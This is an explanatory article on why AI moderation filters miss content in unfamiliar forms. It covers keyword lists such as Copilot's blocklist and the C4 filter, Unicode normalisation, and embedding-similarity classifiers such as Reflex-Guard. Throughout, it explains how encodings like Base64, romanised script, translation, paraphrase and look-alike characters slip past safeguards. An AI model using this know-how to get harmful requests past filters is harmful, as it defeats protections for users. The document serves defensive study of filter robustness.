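# Why moderation classifiers fail on unfamiliar encodings: keyword lists, embedding similarity and novel formats

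## What moderation filters do and what "out of distribution" means

A moderation filter is an automatic check that allows, blocks or flags text on its way into or out of an AI model. Companies add filters because models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes comply with them anyway. Because a filter is separate from the model, an operator can add one to a model it cannot retrain or inspect, as *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

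Filters do best on text like the examples their developers collected when building them. They often do much worse on the same content in another form, such as a different script, altered spelling, or a software agent's log instead of a chat. The size of the drop depends partly on how the filter classifies text.

### From prompt to answer

On Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, a set of classification models checks each prompt for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, they give each category one of four severity levels from "safe" to "high". Microsoft sets the default cut-off for categories such as hate and violence at "medium". If the prompt is too severe, the user gets an error. Otherwise the model writes an answer, and the same system checks it. If the answer appears on screen piece by piece, the service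 stops when the filter detects a problem.

An input filter checks the prompt, and an output filter checks the answer. One classifier can do both jobs. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes such a classifier, which the Singapore government offers on its AI Guardian platform. The classifier flags local slang that OpenAI's moderation service lets through.

Using both filters is safer than using one, but it blocks many good answers. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, compared the arrangements on 1,250 hand-written conversations, deliberately rich in harmful material. With no filter, 3.68% of the conversations ended with a harmful answer displayed. The share fell to 2.40% with an output filter alone, 1.28% with an input filter alone and 0.96% with both. The share of conversations that ended with a safe and relevant answer was 85.68% with the output filter, 47.84%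 with the input filter and 45.84% with both. The input filter probably lowers this share because it blocks many prompts that the model would have handled safely by itself. If the model is an agent that sends emails or changes files, however, an output filter may check only after the action.

### Three ways to reach a verdict

The simplest filter is a word list. It compares the text with stored words or patterns and flags a match. This is cheap and easy to inspect, and it covers exactly what is on the list. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared four filters for training data, one of them a word list, with three guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a prompt or an answer is unsafe. None of the four filters flagged 257,210 of the sentences. The guard models each called between 3,921 and 10,800 of those sentences unsafe. The categories they flagged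 most were intellectual property, privacy and politics, where offensive words are a poor guide. (Guard models make mistakes too, so these are disagreements and not proven misses.)

A similarity filter stores whole examples of unwanted text. It turns each new message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and flags the message if its embedding is close to that of a stored example.

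A trained classifier learns from texts that developers have labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its output fits the labels. The classifier then gives each new message a score, usually an estimate of the probability that the message is unsafe, without looking up stored words or examples. Guard models are classifiers of this kind. Many deployments combine trained classifiers with keyword lists or embedding similarity.

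### Recall, false positives and the threshold

A moderation filter flags a text x when its score S(x) is above a threshold t, which someone has to choose. Recall is the share of unsafe texts that the filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of safe texts that it flags. Raising t either lowers these rates or leaves them unchanged.

If a service handles 1,000,000 messages and 1,000 of them are unsafe, a filter with 90% recall catches 900. Even with a false positive rate of 1%, it also wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 safe messages. About 8% of its 10,890 flags are therefore correct.

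Harmful content can be even rarer in real traffic. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found self-harm in 0.04% of a sample of prompts to OpenAI's models and hateful content with threats in 0.017%. At a rate of 0.04%, about 3.5% of the same filter's flags would be correct. Operators therefore set thresholds high, which lowers recall. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the Azure filter at its "medium" setting missed 30 of the 46 harmful answers, a recall of 35%.

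### Familiar and unfamiliar text

A classifier's training distribution is the range of texts its training examples come from, including how often each kind of text occurs. A text is out of distribution when it differs from that range in a way that matters for classification. Every new message differs from the training examples somehow, but most differences are harmless.

Ordinary testing does not reveal the problem, because developers usually test on examples set aside from the same collection they used for training. In *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), an entry in a text-analysis competition, a multilingual safety classifier scored 0.834 out of 1 on validation data of this kind and 0.448 on the competition's test data, which came from a different distribution.

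A guard model's safety score estimates whether a text is safe, not whether it resembles anything in the training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) treat these as separate questions in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*.

Text can be unfamiliar to a classifier in three ways that are easy to confuse. A new topic is a kind of harm missing from the training examples, though it may be written in plain words. For example, a classifier trained on insults and threats might be given a leak of private data. A new framing keeps the topic and the ordinary language but changes the wording or the setting, such as by putting a question in a story. A new encoding keeps the content but changes the symbols, such as by writing the same words in another alphabet.

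*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) divides the features of a text into semantic ones, which are closely tied to the correct label, and background ones, which do not depend on it. A new topic mostly changes the semantic features, so the developers may never have taught the classifier the correct label. A new framing or encoding mostly changes the background features, so the correct label stays the same, and a filter that changes its label has made a mistake on content it was supposed to cover.

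Rewording alone often causes such mistakes. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six guard models on paraphrases that kept the meaning. When a model had been confident that a text was unsafe, its verdict flipped at rates between 36% and 75%, compared with less than 1% when it had been confident that a text was safe.

The cleanest comparison of encodings comes from Bangla, which people write both in its own script and in Latin letters. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) transliterated prompts from Bangla script into Latin letters without changing the words or their order. Six general language models, acting as classifiers, missed on average 47.0% of the unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 63.4% in Latin letters. Two of three dedicated guard models missed roughly twice as many in Latin letters. The third, Llama Guard 3, missed more than half in both scripts, with 57.3%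 in Bangla script and 51.8% in Latin letters. A program produced the romanised prompts and nobody checked them by hand, so real users' spelling may give different figures.

Translation also changes the format of a text. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) compared it directly with rewording in tests of 19 guards that judge the actions of AI agents. The tests altered only the user's request and kept the action being judged identical. Rewording the request in English changed the verdicts of general-purpose guards by at most 1.4 percentage points more than a trivial change of spacing did. On the same measure, translation changed the verdicts of the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters by an average of 1.5 points for French and 4.4 for Amharic. These effects are far smaller than those in *Guarding the Meaning*, which is unsurprising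 because the paraphrases there altered the text the guard had to judge.

### Where the failure happens

A filter can fail on unfamiliar text in different ways. It may be unable to read the symbols, it may read them but represent them badly, or it may produce a usable score and compare it with a badly set threshold. These failures need different remedies, so knowing only that a text is unfamiliar is not enough to fix the filter.

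A word list that contains only Bangla script can't match anything in a romanised sentence. Language models can fail in a similar way. Kabir and colleagues tested six models, and one of them, Command A+, let through 49.2% of the unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 87.8% in Latin letters. When it had to answer the prompts, it gave harmful help less often in the romanised form (17.8% of cases against 32.0%), but it handled merely offensive prompts far worse. Kabir and colleagues take this as a sign that the model did not understand the romanised text.

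If neither the filter nor the model can read a request, the danger is limited, because the model can hardly fulfil a request it cannot read. The combination is worse in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, whose misses rose from 51.8% to 61.2% under romanisation while its harmful answers rose from 44.2% to 53.0%. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt named the underlying gap "mismatched generalization", meaning that a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training did not cover. Adding a separate filter creates another place where this gap can arise, because the filter and the model were trained differently.

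Bad representation is harder to spot. Kabir and colleagues built their classifier on a language model whose general training had included transliterated text, so romanised Bangla was not new to it. But when they trained the classifier for safety on Bangla script alone, it scored 87.2 on that script and only 39.4 on romanised prompts. (The score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 100 and combines missed and wrong labels across four levels of severity.) Training on Bangla script, romanised text and mixed-language text together raised the romanised score to 84.4. The model could probably process romanised text all along, but safety training on Bangla script alone had not taught it to classify that text by severity.

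A classifier can also fail when the text stays the same but its representation changes. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated a company updating its embedding model while keeping the old safety classifier. Shifts of only 1% to 2% in the embeddings were enough to make the classifier fail. Its accuracy could drop to 50–55%, close to chance, while its average confidence stayed at 70–75%, so an operator who monitored only confidence would have missed the failure.

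Thresholds fail when the same score corresponds to different accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar text. If a model's scores are well calibrated, verdicts given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested public guard models on agent logs and on judgements under custom policies, formats outside the models' training data. Every guard had an average gap of more than 30 percentage points between confidence and accuracy on at least one of these formats. A threshold chosen on ordinary chat is therefore unreliable on such formats.

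Filters can err by blocking too much. In the study by Demirkiran and Ernstberger, the rate at which Nemotron 3.5, a 30-billion-parameter guard, wrongly blocked safe actions rose by 4.7 percentage points when the request was in German and 5.0 points when it was in Amharic, with no loss of recall in either language. The guard seems still able to detect attacks, but its scores have all shifted upwards.

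### Why the default answer is "safe"

This kind of over-blocking is less common than failing to flag unfamiliar text at all. Word lists and similarity filters miss such text because they flag only matches, and it produces none. Some services also let text through when the filter itself fails. If the Azure filter is down or too slow, for example, Microsoft completes the request without filtering and attaches an error message for the developer.

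Trained classifiers have no such explicit rule, but they may behave as if they did. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that the output of neural networks often moves towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. An unfamiliar input overlaps less with the patterns the network's weights respond to, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The network's built-in constants then mostly determine the output, which is close to the best guess possible without the input.

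For a classifier it is easy to work out what that guess is. Let p be the share of unsafe texts in the training data, and suppose the classifier had to give every text the same probability q of being unsafe. Under the usual training objective its average loss would be

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = p. A classifier that learned from nine safe texts for every unsafe one would therefore drift towards 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the message passes. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) adds that such a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than a wild one.

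Applying this pattern to moderation filters is an inference, because only one of the eight datasets Kang and colleagues used was text. They also found that inputs designed to fool a network do not follow the pattern. A filter trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts would fall back to a score near 0.5, where a slight change in threshold could change the verdict. Still, a result from Feng and colleagues is consistent with the pattern. They set a guard model's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, then gave it 500 harmless conversations in Swahili, a language outside its safety training. It flagged none of them. Those verdicts were correct, but they show that unfamiliarity alone did not raise scores above the threshold.

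An operator could reverse the default and block whatever looks unfamiliar. Suppose 2% of the million messages in the example are harmless texts in an unfamiliar format. Blocking them all would add 20,000 wrong flags, about twice as many as the filter already raises.

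## Keyword lists: GitHub Copilot's blocked words and the C4 web filter

A word list can block harmless text as well as miss harmful text, because it compares characters and ignores meaning. Two well-documented examples are the list GitHub built into Copilot, its programming assistant, and the list Google researchers used to clean web pages before training language models on them.

### How matching works

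A list filter splits the text into words or scans it character by character. It then standardizes the text, for example by changing capitals to lower case, and compares it with the entries on the list. If an entry matches, the filter blocks the text or flags it for human review.

Suppose a spam filter has the word "lottery" on its list. It blocks "Claim your lottery winnings today", as intended, but it misses "Claim your prize draw winnings today" and wrongly blocks "The school assigns places by lottery". The operator has to edit the list to fix either mistake. Adjusting the threshold won't help, because a simple list produces only two scores, 1 for a match and 0 for no match.

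The type of matching determines how many variants an entry covers. Exact matching compares whole words or phrases. According to *Denied words*, a help page for a chatbot product, an entry for "crypto" matches "CRYPTO" and "crypto!" but not "cryptography" or "encrypt".

Substring matching looks for the entry anywhere in the text, including inside longer words. WordFilter, which the programmer Darius Kazemi wrote for Twitter bots, works this way. Veale (2024) points out in *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails* that it therefore blocks "homology" and the name of the English town of Scunthorpe.

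Pattern matching uses regular expressions, each of which describes a set of strings. One pattern can cover both "lottery" and "lotteries", whereas a substring search for "lottery" misses the plural. Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI* tells customers to mark each entry as an exact match or a pattern. Stream, which sells moderation tools, keeps patterns in a separate filter, but its word lists can also detect plurals and some common respellings.

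Broader matching catches more variants but also produces more false hits. It still catches a variant only if someone has thought of it or of a rule that covers it.

### What Unicode normalisation repairs

Some variants look identical to a reader. Computers store text as numbers, and the Unicode standard assigns a number to each character. A "Ç" can be stored as a single character or as a "C" followed by a separate cedilla, and a simple comparison treats the two as different.

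Unicode normalisation rewrites such variants into one standard form. The algorithm breaks each character into its components, puts any accents in a fixed order and, in some forms, recombines them. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four forms. Two merge only sequences that represent the same character and should look identical. The other two also merge characters that look different but are closely related, such as superscript and ordinary digits, wide and narrow letters, or the joined "fi" used in print and the separate letters "f" and "i".

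These stronger forms can change the meaning of a text, for example by turning 2⁵ into 25, and the Consortium warns against applying them blindly. A moderation filter can avoid most of the damage by normalising a copy for comparison and keeping the original unchanged.

Normalisation is itself a kind of list, since it merges only the variants in the Consortium's tables. It leaves text made up of basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation unchanged. Misspellings, romanised Bangla and Base64, which represents data using basic Latin characters, therefore all come through as they were. (Reversing Base64 takes a separate decoding step before classification.)

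Normalisation also keeps letters from different alphabets apart, even if they look identical, as the Latin and Cyrillic "a" do. The Unicode Consortium lists such look-alikes in a separate table, which it describes in *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026). The table is meant for detecting deceptive names, such as a fake "admin" account, not for rewriting ordinary text. It covers about 6,565 characters, according to the developer paultendo in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. Because the table and NFKC, one of the stronger normalisation forms, disagree on those 31 characters, a filter that uses both can get different results depending on which it applies first. The Consortium also says that checking rarely used scripts for look-alikes has not been a priority.

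A filter could go further and delete invisible characters before comparing. This would rarely matter in English, but it could create errors in other languages. The Consortium gives a Persian example in which a single invisible character distinguishes the word for "a letter" from the word for "names of".

### Copilot's blocked words

GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that it came with a list of 1,170 blocked words. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list screened both what the programmer had written and what Copilot was about to suggest.

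GitHub stored the words as hashes. A hash function always turns the same word into the same code, and the code is hard to reverse. Copilot could therefore check text against the list without containing a readable list of slurs. But Dolan-Gavitt (2021), in *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format*, adapted password-guessing software to recover the words.

Besides offensive terms, the list contained "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt told NYU that the list was "not a very sophisticated approach" and that some entries seemed meant more to spare the company embarrassment than to protect users from offensive text. That would explain the political terms, since a suggestion containing "Palestine" is usually harmless but a bad one could attract a lot of attention.

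In an archived forum thread, *Copilot stops working on gender*, programmers complained that suggestions stopped in files containing words such as "gender" or "sex". One worked in the fashion industry, where databases routinely include age and gender as categories. The complaints illustrate how a word that looks sensitive in conversation can be ordinary in another format. However, these are the users' own diagnoses, and they don't show how often the list blocked harmless code.

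Hashing also means that each variant spelling needs its own entry, because changing one letter of a word normally changes its hash. Because the hashed list is unreadable, a programmer whose suggestions stop can't look up why.

Operators have a reason for this secrecy, since people can easily avoid a word list once they know what is on it. Veale describes how the writer Ian Bogost nevertheless discovered words that Coca-Cola blocked in a 2016 campaign that let the public add text to animated images. Bogost ran an English dictionary through the company's app, which rejected "capitalism", "igloo" and "taco". Few of the blocked words were offensive alone, but many could form part of an insult or an attack on the company. Coca-Cola had reason to be nervous, because a year earlier people had tricked its official bot into repeating passages from *Mein Kampf*.

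Veale concludes that short lists are ineffective and long ones block too much. This seems right when the aim is to block an idea, because people can express the idea in other words and the listed words also have unrelated uses.

### The pages missing from C4

The C4 list filtered training data rather than chat messages. It is still useful evidence about keyword matching because researchers could examine the text it removed, which is rarely possible with a commercial filter.

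C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages that Google researchers built to train a language model called T5. They started from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and applied several filters. One removed every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words.

The list, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, came from the image library Shutterstock, which used it to filter search suggestions and recommendations. Shutterstock acknowledges that the choice of words is subjective and depends on what the company would not want to suggest to people. When C4 used the list, a false match removed an entire page rather than a single search suggestion.

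*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made with all the same filters except the word list. That version had 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens (the words, word pieces and punctuation marks that software splits text into). C4 had 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens, so the list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens.

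It follows that the removed pages were unusually long, at about 1,400 tokens on average compared with 430 for the pages that stayed. Some of this is what one would expect from any list. If each word on a page has a small, independent probability e of being on the list, the probability that a page of n words contains at least one listed word is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

With e at one in 10,000, this is about 4% for a page of 430 words and 13% for one of 1,400. Real words are not independent of each other, but a rule that acts on a single match still becomes stricter as texts get longer. The same problem arises in a chat filter when a user pastes in a long report.

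Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages and used a clustering algorithm to sort them by vocabulary into 50 groups, giving more weight to words that were rare on other pages. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the others consisted of hate speech, but there were also groups on science, medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

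The researchers then searched for 22 kinds of identity term, such as words for religions, ethnic groups and sexual orientations. For each term they calculated the pointwise mutual information between a mention m and removal r,

log [P(m, r) / (P(m) P(r))],

which is zero if the two are independent and positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Terms for sexual orientation had the strongest link with removal.

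This could be because pornographic pages often contain such terms, and a manual check suggests that this is much of the explanation. In a sample of 50 pages, Dodge and colleagues judged only 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. The sample is too small for precise estimates, but it included pages about same-sex marriage and relationships that a filter for obscene material should not have removed.

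The differences between dialects were much larger. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to assign each page to the variety of English it most resembled. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English, 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of pages were in White-aligned English and 0.07% were in African American English.

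These rates are uncertain because the model learned from 60 million tweets and may have mislabeled many web pages, which are a different format. The measurement may also be partly circular, since the list includes a reclaimed slur that is less offensive when Black speakers use it, and that word could itself have led the model to label a page African American English. Even so, it would take a lot of mislabeling to explain the gap between 42% and 6.2%.

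Unlike blocking a message, removing a page from training data doesn't give any user an error, but the model learns less about the kinds of text removed. Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on such data to perform worse on text from and about the groups whose text was removed most often. They also found a small side effect in T5. Its developers derived its vocabulary from the cleaned pages, so it has no single tokens for the blocked words and splits "sex" into "s" and "ex". A safety classifier built on such a model would start from training data with few examples of some of the words it most needed to recognise.

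Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web data, partly because hateful or lewd text often contains no listed word. Some later developers applied lists to web addresses instead of page text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes filtering pages with a list of 4.6 million blocked domains and a score for suspicious words in the address, weighted by severity. These rules can keep a medical page that has one listed word in its text, but they can also keep an offensive page at an innocent-looking address, unless a later step removes it.

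### Why services still use lists

Despite these problems, the large cloud services offer word lists. Microsoft tells customers of Azure AI Content Safety, its moderation service, that the default classifiers are enough for most purposes and that lists are for terms specific to their needs. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* describes filters for broad categories such as hate and insults on Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models. Customers can use separate word lists to block profanity or the names of competitors and products.

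A keyword list works well for blocking a competitor's name, because the name itself is unwanted and has few common variants. It is less suited to hate speech, which has no such fixed form.

Lists are also fast. With exact matching, a program can look up each word directly, so a list of 10,000 entries takes hardly longer to check than one of 100. On Azure, a customer can end the analysis as soon as an entry matches, without running the classifiers.

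Keyword lists are also predictable. The same list always gives the same result on the same text, and adding an entry can change the verdict only on texts that match it, whereas retraining a classifier may change its verdict on any text. This makes lists convenient in an emergency. If an unwanted phrase starts to spread, an operator can add it to an Azure list, and the change usually takes effect within five minutes.

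Mistakes are also easy to trace. When text matches an Azure list, the service reports which entry it matched. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a setting that reports matches without blocking anything. Before blocking a word, an operator could use this setting to see how often it occurs in real traffic, and so discover that "gender" is common in code.

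Both services limit lists to a fairly small size. Azure allows 10,000 terms across all of a customer's lists. Bedrock allows 10,000 custom entries of up to three words each, in addition to a profanity list that AWS maintains. Bedrock's word filters catch only exact matches. Microsoft's ready-made profanity list for Azure OpenAI is in English.

Veale is critical of word lists, but still thinks a system that generates new text should never run without one. Veale's example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, was soon posting racist abuse, and went offline in less than 24 hours. Veale argues that even a naive filter would have caught the slurs.

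Veale also points out that a system can reasonably be overzealous in filtering its own output, because it can replace any harmless sentence it rejects. Rejecting what a person has written is more serious, because that person may have no other way to say it and is entitled to an explanation. Copilot's list applied to both its own output and the programmer's text, which is why a programmer could lose suggestions by naming a database column "gender".

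## Embedding similarity: a prompt filter tested with and without a decoding step

A word list misses an unwanted idea when someone expresses it in other words. Filters based on embeddings can catch many rewordings, because texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. But this works only if the embedding captures the text's meaning. A filter called Reflex-Guard caught 7 of 100 harmful prompts written in Base64, but caught all 100 when it decoded them first.

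### How a text becomes an embedding

An embedding model splits a text into tokens and looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each one. It then adjusts each vector based on the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets a different vector in "river bank" than in "bank loan".

To get a single vector for the whole text, many models average the token vectors h₁ to hₙ:

e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n.

They then divide the result by its length ‖e‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose a text has two tokens with the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 2). Their average is (2, 1.5), which has length 2.5, so the final embedding is (0.8, 0.6). After this step every embedding has length 1, so embeddings differ only in direction.

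The directions get their meaning from training. According to the documentation for *bge-base-en-v1.5*, a popular embedding model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the developers trained it on a large collection of paired texts with contrastive learning, which moves the embeddings of related texts together and those of unrelated texts apart. Unless some of the pairs contain encoded text, nothing in this training would move a Base64 string near the sentence it encodes.

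Word lists become stricter as texts get longer, but averaged embeddings tend to become less strict, because one harmful sentence in a long harmless document changes the average only slightly. With the BAAI model, text after the first 512 tokens also has no effect on the embedding unless the operator splits the document.

### Cosine similarity

The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity,

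cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For vectors of length 1, the bottom of the fraction is 1, so u · v is enough.

Suppose a filter stores one harmful example at (0.8, 0.6) and flags any text with a similarity of at least 0.8. A paraphrase at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the filter flags it even if it shares no words with the example.

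Suppose someone sends the same request in an encoding that the model cannot interpret, and the message's embedding is (−0.6, 0.8). The similarity is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, and the message passes. A harmless recipe at (0.6, −0.8) also scores 0. The operator can't tell from the score whether a message is about something else or the model failed to interpret it, although an unusually large distance from all familiar text could be a warning sign.

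With real models, unrelated texts don't usually score 0. BAAI warns that similarity scores from its BGE models mostly fall between 0.6 and 1, so even two unrelated sentences can score above 0.5. Version 1.5 reduces this problem. BAAI advises users to choose a threshold based on the scores in their own data, and suggests values such as 0.8 or 0.9. An operator who switches embedding models therefore can't assume that the old threshold still works.

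### Three designs

The simplest embedding filter looks for the nearest stored example. As Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues explain in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), the operator keeps the embeddings s₁ to sₖ of known attack prompts in a database. The score of a new message x is its highest similarity to any of them,

S(x) = max cos(e(x), sᵢ).

The operator can add a new example at any time without retraining, but Jaiswal and colleagues note that the filter performs poorly on new attacks whose embeddings are far from everything in the database.

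Another design uses a short, fixed list of reference concepts instead of whole examples. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 compares the embedding of each finished picture with 17 concept vectors and blocks the picture if it is too similar to any of them (Boykis, 2022). Hugging Face's *safety checker* gives each concept its own threshold and includes three more "special care" vectors.

The third design is a classifier trained on embeddings. Developers embed texts that they have labeled harmful or harmless, and the classifier learns which regions contain which kind. In logistic regression, the simplest version, training finds a weight for each number in the embedding x, plus a constant b. The probability of harm is then

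p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b)),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not an embedding. *InGuard* (2026) uses a small neural network instead. It averages the token embeddings of a prompt for an image generator and rates the prompt separately for pornography, gore and protected intellectual property.

Like a word list, the nearest-example and concept-list filters let unfamiliar text pass by default. But a trained classifier assigns a score to every point in the embedding space, including points far from any training example. Whether it blocks an uninterpretable string therefore depends on where the string's embedding falls.

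### How Reflex-Guard works

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained classifier designed to be fast and private. Guard models with billions of parameters can add a quarter of a second to each request, and cloud moderation services require the operator to send users' prompts to another company. Reflex-Guard runs on the operator's own hardware and uses BAAI's small English embedding model, which has 33 million parameters and converts each prompt into 384 numbers. Creating an embedding took about 35 milliseconds on an ordinary data-center graphics chip, and the fastest classifier added 2 more.

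The filter first searches the prompt for Base64 text. If it finds any, it decodes that text and adds the marker "DECODED". It then embeds the result, calculates a probability of harm and blocks the prompt if the probability is at least 0.25.

Ahmed and colleagues trained seven kinds of classifier on 26,000 prompts. Half were harmful prompts from an Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke bad answers from an AI model, and half were harmless instructions from the AlpacaEval collection. The best classifier adds up the results of many small decision trees, each correcting errors made by earlier ones. On the main test, it flagged 95.9% of the harmful prompts (recall), and 95.2% of the prompts it flagged were harmful (precision).

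Logistic regression did almost as well, with a recall of 94.7%. It can only divide the space with a flat boundary, so the harmful and harmless prompts must have been easy to separate. The lowest recall, 86.0%, came from a classifier that labels a prompt by a vote among the labels of the five most similar training prompts. Of the seven classifiers, this one is the most similar to a nearest-example filter, although it also stores harmless examples.

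The high precision depends on about half the test prompts being harmful. That precision implies that the filter wrongly flagged roughly 5% of the harmless prompts. At that rate, a million messages containing 1,000 unsafe ones would produce about 50,000 wrong flags, and only 2% of all flags would be correct. An operator with such traffic would need a higher threshold or a second check.

### What decoding changed

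Base64 text looks like a random mix of letters, digits and a few symbols. An embedding model's tokenizer still splits it into pieces, but these pieces don't correspond to the words in the original text.

Ahmed and colleagues tested their best classifier on 100 harmful prompts in Base64. It caught 7 without the decoding step and all 100 with it, and the average probability of harm rose from 0.09 to 0.63. The prompts and classifier were the same both times, so the difference must come from the decoding, which takes less than 0.1 milliseconds.

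The average of 0.09 is surprisingly low. A neural network that falls back on the best guess from its training data would have given about 0.5, since half the training prompts were harmful. This classifier uses decision trees and may behave differently, but Ahmed and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that undecoded Base64 lies close to harmless prompts in the embedding space, so the classifier scored the strings as harmless.

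The filter also caught all 60 harmful prompts in a test where meaningless characters followed a readable request, so unusual characters alone did not cause its failures. The embedding model could still represent the meaning of the request, and the average score was 0.79.

The experiment did not include any harmless text in Base64, so a filter that blocked everything in Base64 would also have caught 100 out of 100. Such a filter would block harmless data too, because programmers often use Base64 to put images, certificates and other data into text files. The marker "DECODED" might itself raise the score, which makes it harder to tell whether the filter is responding to the content. Running the same test on 100 harmless encoded prompts would show how much of the improvement comes from the decoded content.

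The rule for finding Base64 is also too broad as printed in the paper. Base64 represents every three bytes as four characters, and the rule looks for any four consecutive characters from the Base64 alphabet. That alphabet includes all the English letters, so the rule matches almost any English sentence. For example, "moon" is valid Base64, but it decodes to three bytes that are not readable text. The software probably uses a stricter rule, because replacing ordinary words with gibberish would have ruined the results on normal prompts.

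*Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026), a paper on finding personal data in web traffic, describes a more careful approach. The system tries to decode a string only if it matches a conservative pattern, and accepts the result only if most of its characters are printable. It also keeps the original text. A moderation filter could do the same and run the classifier on both versions, so that the original would still be checked if the decoding was wrong.

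### Harmful prompts in ordinary wording

Decoding doesn't help the filter catch harmful requests that are already in plain language. Ahmed and colleagues tested 60 prompts with harmful requests in ordinary, harmless-sounding wording. The filter caught none of them at the default threshold of 0.25 and all of them at 0.03.

| Threshold | Recall on other harmful prompts | Share of the 60 prompts caught |
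|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 98.7% | 100% |
| 0.04 | 98.1% | 75% |
| 0.05 | 97.6% | 58% |
| 0.06 | 97.0% | 33% |
| 0.07 | 96.5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 95.9% | 0% |

The filter missed these prompts because its default threshold was far too high. They scored above the average for typical harmless prompts, 0.0021, so the embeddings contained some sign of harm.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.03 for prompts that resemble this family and 0.25 for everything else. That could work, but they chose 0.03 after seeing how these 60 prompts scored. The table suggests that the filter could miss most similar prompts from another source if they scored only 0.03 lower. The strict threshold would also apply to honest users who phrase their requests similarly, and the study doesn't measure how many of those requests it would block.

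Several of the reported figures also contradict each other. The paper puts most of the 60 scores between 0.019 and 0.023, but a threshold of 0.03 would then have missed most of the prompts. The table implies scores between 0.03 and 0.07, which fits the reported average of 0.05, so the range of 0.019 to 0.023 is probably wrong.

The false-alarm figures are a bigger problem because they can't all be true of the same test. According to the paper, none of the 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.027, so a threshold of 0.03 would cause no false alarms. But if the filter caught 95.9% of the 2,568 harmful test prompts with a precision of 95.2%, it must have wrongly flagged about 120 harmless ones at the much higher threshold of 0.25. The text also gives the recall as 99.1% at 0.25 and 98.7% at 0.03, which is impossible because lowering a threshold never reduces recall.

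The paper has blank templates where the author biographies should be, so it may be an early draft. Its exact percentages need checking before anyone relies on them. The jump from 7 to 100 is much larger than any of these discrepancies, but the claim that a threshold of 0.03 produces no false alarms is doubtful.

### Did the classifier learn harm or the source?

All the harmless prompts came from AlpacaEval, and all the harmful ones from other collections. Because collections differ in style, length, typical topics and punctuation, a classifier can score well by learning to recognize AlpacaEval prompts, without learning much about harm.

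For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained classifiers on the numbers that language models compute internally when they process each prompt. Like sentence embeddings, these numbers form vectors that represent text. One classifier identified the dataset each prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Many of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, and for those, knowing the dataset was enough to know the label.

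Fomin then measured how well classifiers detect attacks in datasets they weren't trained on, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. With Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, the AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. On one dataset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%.

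The classifier's learning to recognize which dataset a prompt came from may not explain the whole drop. Fomin removed 14 features that seemed specific to particular datasets, and the AUC hardly changed. Several standard methods for making classifiers generalize better didn't eliminate the drop either.

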